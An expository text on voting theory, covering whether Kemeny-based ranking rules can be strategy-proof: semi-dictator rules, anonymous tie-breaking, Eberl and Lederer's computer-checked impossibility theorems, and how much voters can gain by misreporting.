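Athanasoglou (2016), in *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*, found that the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof for up to three alternatives but not for more. The paper left open whether a rule that allows every ranking as a possible result could be strategy-proof without being a dictatorship. Such rules exist, but the known ones are close to dictatorships.

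A semi-dictator rule starts from one voter's ballot and lets the others decide the order of the alternatives in certain pairs of neighbouring places. For example, with two voters and five alternatives, the second voter might order the alternatives in places 1 and 2 and those in places 4 and 5. If the semi-dictator submits abcde and the second voter submits edcba, the result is baced.

Any two such pairs must have at least one place between them. Suppose instead that the second voter decides the order within places 1 and 2 and within places 3 and 4, and submits badce. If the semi-dictator honestly submits abcde, the result is badce, at distance 2. But if the semi-dictator submits acbde, the pairs become a with c and b with d, and the second voter agrees with the submitted order of both. The result is then acbde, at distance 1 from the semi-dictator's true ranking.

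Athanasoglou and colleagues prove that, for two voters, these are the only rules that are neutral, strategy-proof and unanimous, meaning that the result puts x above y whenever both voters do. A rule for two voters is unanimous exactly when it always returns a ranking closest to the votes. These rules are therefore the only neutral ways of breaking the Kemeny rule's ties for two voters that give neither voter a reason to lie.

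With more voters, everyone except the semi-dictator votes on each of the pairs, for example by majority if their number is odd. These rules remain neutral, unanimous and strategy-proof. For three voters and three alternatives, the median rules are another possibility.

Having a semi-dictator makes voters' influence very unequal. With m alternatives, the other voters can decide at most (m + 1)/3 pairs, rounded down. For ten applicants, they decide at most three of the 45 pairs, and the semi-dictator decides at least 42. Few committees would accept this inequality just to remove the temptation to lie.

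### Keeping anonymity: four alternatives

Alphabetical tie-breaking worked for three alternatives, but with four, a voter can gain by misreporting even when there are only two voters. Suppose the truthful ballots are dacb and bcda. They agree only that d is above a, so the rule returns bcda, the alphabetically first ranking that places d above a. This ranking agrees with the first voter's on only one of the six pairs. If that voter instead submits adcb, the exact reverse of the other ballot, all 24 rankings tie and the rule returns abcd, which agrees with dacb on two pairs.

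Another tie-breaking method does work for these numbers. Athanasoglou and colleagues wrote the requirements as an integer program and used a computer to find an anonymous, unanimous, strategy-proof rule. Because the rule is unanimous and there are two voters, it always returns a closest ranking. It places a designated loser as low as unanimity allows.

Over all 576 profiles, the designated loser comes first 36 times, exactly when both voters rank it first, and last 300 times. Each of the other three applicants comes first 180 times and last 92 times. The rule treats the voters equally and gives them no reason to lie, but it puts the designated loser at a severe disadvantage.

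With more voters, it becomes harder to find such a rule. Eberl and Lederer give an example with five voters in which a lie pays under the Kemeny rule. After renaming the alternatives so that it works with alphabetical tie-breaking, the ballots are

dbac, acdb, cbda, bacd, dcab.

The voters split 3–2 on every pair. Majorities prefer c to d, c to b, d to b, d to a, b to a, and a to c. Only the last of these preferences conflicts with the ranking cdba, which has a total distance of 13 from the votes. No other ranking is as close. The fourth voter's true ranking, bacd, is at distance 4 from cdba.

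Now the fourth voter submits abcd, which reverses the majority between a and b. The majorities for a over c, c over d and d over a form a cycle, and the rankings acdb, cdab and dacb tie at a total distance of 13 from the votes. Alphabetical order selects acdb, which is at distance 3 from the fourth voter's true ranking and closer to it than the ranking selected when the voter answered truthfully.

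The voter gains from the lie by Nishimura and Ok's standard as well as by the Kemeny distance, which may seem a poor measure of what they want because their favourite, b, has fallen from third to last. Of the eleven possible sets of two or more available applicants, the honest result selects the applicant the voter likes best from two, and the result of the lie does so from four.

The lie works only because of the tie-breaking rule. Both cdab and dacb are at distance 5 from the voter's ranking, but if a different ranking came first in the tie-breaking list, the choice between these two and acdb would be different.

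This lie would have backfired if the list had put either of them ahead of acdb, so one might hope that a better tie-breaking rule could stop every lie.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

For most groups, no such rule exists. Eberl and Lederer prove that no anonymous, unanimous, single-valued rule is strategy-proof if there are

- at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or
- four alternatives and a number of voters that is a multiple of four.

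The theorem isn't limited to the Kemeny rule, and Eberl and Lederer note that it doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

The proof starts with two small cases, one with five alternatives and two voters and the other with four alternatives and four voters. The first case has 14,400 profiles, each with up to 120 possible results. Eberl and Lederer wrote the requirements for this case as a logical formula with more than 59 million clauses and 227,880 variables, one for each combination of a tally and a result that unanimity allows. Some clauses say that each tally has exactly one result, and the others exclude pairs of results that would let a voter gain by lying. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula, showed in under a minute that no such choice satisfies this one. The result was the same for four alternatives and four voters.

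Two arguments extend these cases to more alternatives and more voters. If a suitable rule existed for six alternatives, two voters ranking five could add a sixth at the bottom of both ballots and apply that rule. Unanimity would keep the sixth in last place, so deleting it would leave a suitable rule for five. If a suitable rule existed for four voters, two voters could use it by counting each ballot twice. A voter who lies then changes two identical ballots, one after the other, and neither change can bring the result closer to their true ranking.

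The shortest human-readable proof that Eberl and Lederer could extract covers about 200 profiles, takes more than 20 pages and uses strategy-proofness over 3,000 times. They therefore also used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the whole theorem, including the extension to larger groups. The published Isabelle proof derives the result directly from the definitions, so a reader has to trust only those definitions and Isabelle.

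The rule with the designated loser doesn't contradict the theorem, because two voters with four alternatives fall under neither condition. But it can't be extended to a fifth alternative, and no rule like it exists for four voters. The theorem also leaves out odd numbers of voters, because the computer found suitable rules for four alternatives with three and with five voters. Eberl and Lederer prove an impossibility for at least five alternatives and any odd number of voters from three upwards by strengthening unanimity to require that the result put x above y whenever all voters but one do. If such a rule existed, fixing one voter's ballot would turn it into a unanimous rule for an even number of voters, which the theorem rules out.

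### No tie-breaking rule rescues the Kemeny rule

A second theorem closes most of these gaps for the Kemeny rule. It applies to any rule that returns the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking, as every single-valued version of the Kemeny rule does. According to the Isabelle proof, no such rule is strategy-proof for four alternatives and at least three voters. The same holds for more than four alternatives when there are 9, 11, 13, 15 or at least 17 voters. The theorem doesn't assume anonymity, so letting a chair break ties doesn't make the Kemeny rule strategy-proof in these cases.

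Eberl and Lederer prove the case of nine voters by hand, using two profiles that differ only in one voter's ballot. Each differs by one ballot from five other profiles in which the majorities form a ranking, so the results for those five are fixed. Strategy-proofness then limits how far the result for each of the two profiles can be from various ballots, and only one ranking meets all these limits. That ranking is adcb when the voter submits their true ranking, dbac, and dcba when they submit dbca. The second result is closer to dbac, so the voter gets a better result by lying.

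The rules the computer found for three and five voters must therefore sometimes overrule a ranking that majorities support on every pair. In the cases these theorems cover, a committee that gives up neutrality can use an anonymous rule that returns a single ranking, but no tie-breaking rule will also ensure that every voter does best by answering truthfully.

### How much can a lie gain?

A fixed list does limit which lies can help a voter. Bossert and Sprumont showed in 2014 that under the Kemeny rule with a fixed list, a voter can't lie to get a different ranking that is between their true ranking and the honest result. Any lie that helps must therefore reverse at least one pair that the honest result had right. In the five-voter example, that pair was b above a. Breaking ties with the votes can remove this limit. Under Xia's methods, the honest result had every pair wrong for the voter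 with cba, so lying corrected two pairs without reversing any that were right.

The gain from a lie can still be large. Eberl and Lederer measure it as a ratio, dividing the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the voter after a lie by the number after an honest vote. For the Kemeny rule with ten alternatives, the largest possible ratio is between 35 and 45. For the Borda rule it is infinite, because a voter who agrees with the honest result on no pair can gain some agreement by lying. In Lederer's later version of the paper, the rule with the lowest ratio orders the alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them. With ten alternatives, its ratio is at most eight. These are worst cases, and a voter would need to know a lot about the other ballots to find such a lie.

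The theorems don't apply to lotteries, which can return different rankings for the same ballots. In the five-voter example, if the fourth voter lied and the result were drawn at random from the three tied rankings, that voter's average distance from the result would be 4⅓, compared with 4 after voting honestly, so the lie would no longer help on average. With two voters, adopting one of the ballots by coin toss always returns a closest ranking and gives neither voter a reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if the coin selects it. With more voters, adopting a randomly drawn ballot still gives no one a reason to lie, but that ballot may be far from everyone else's.
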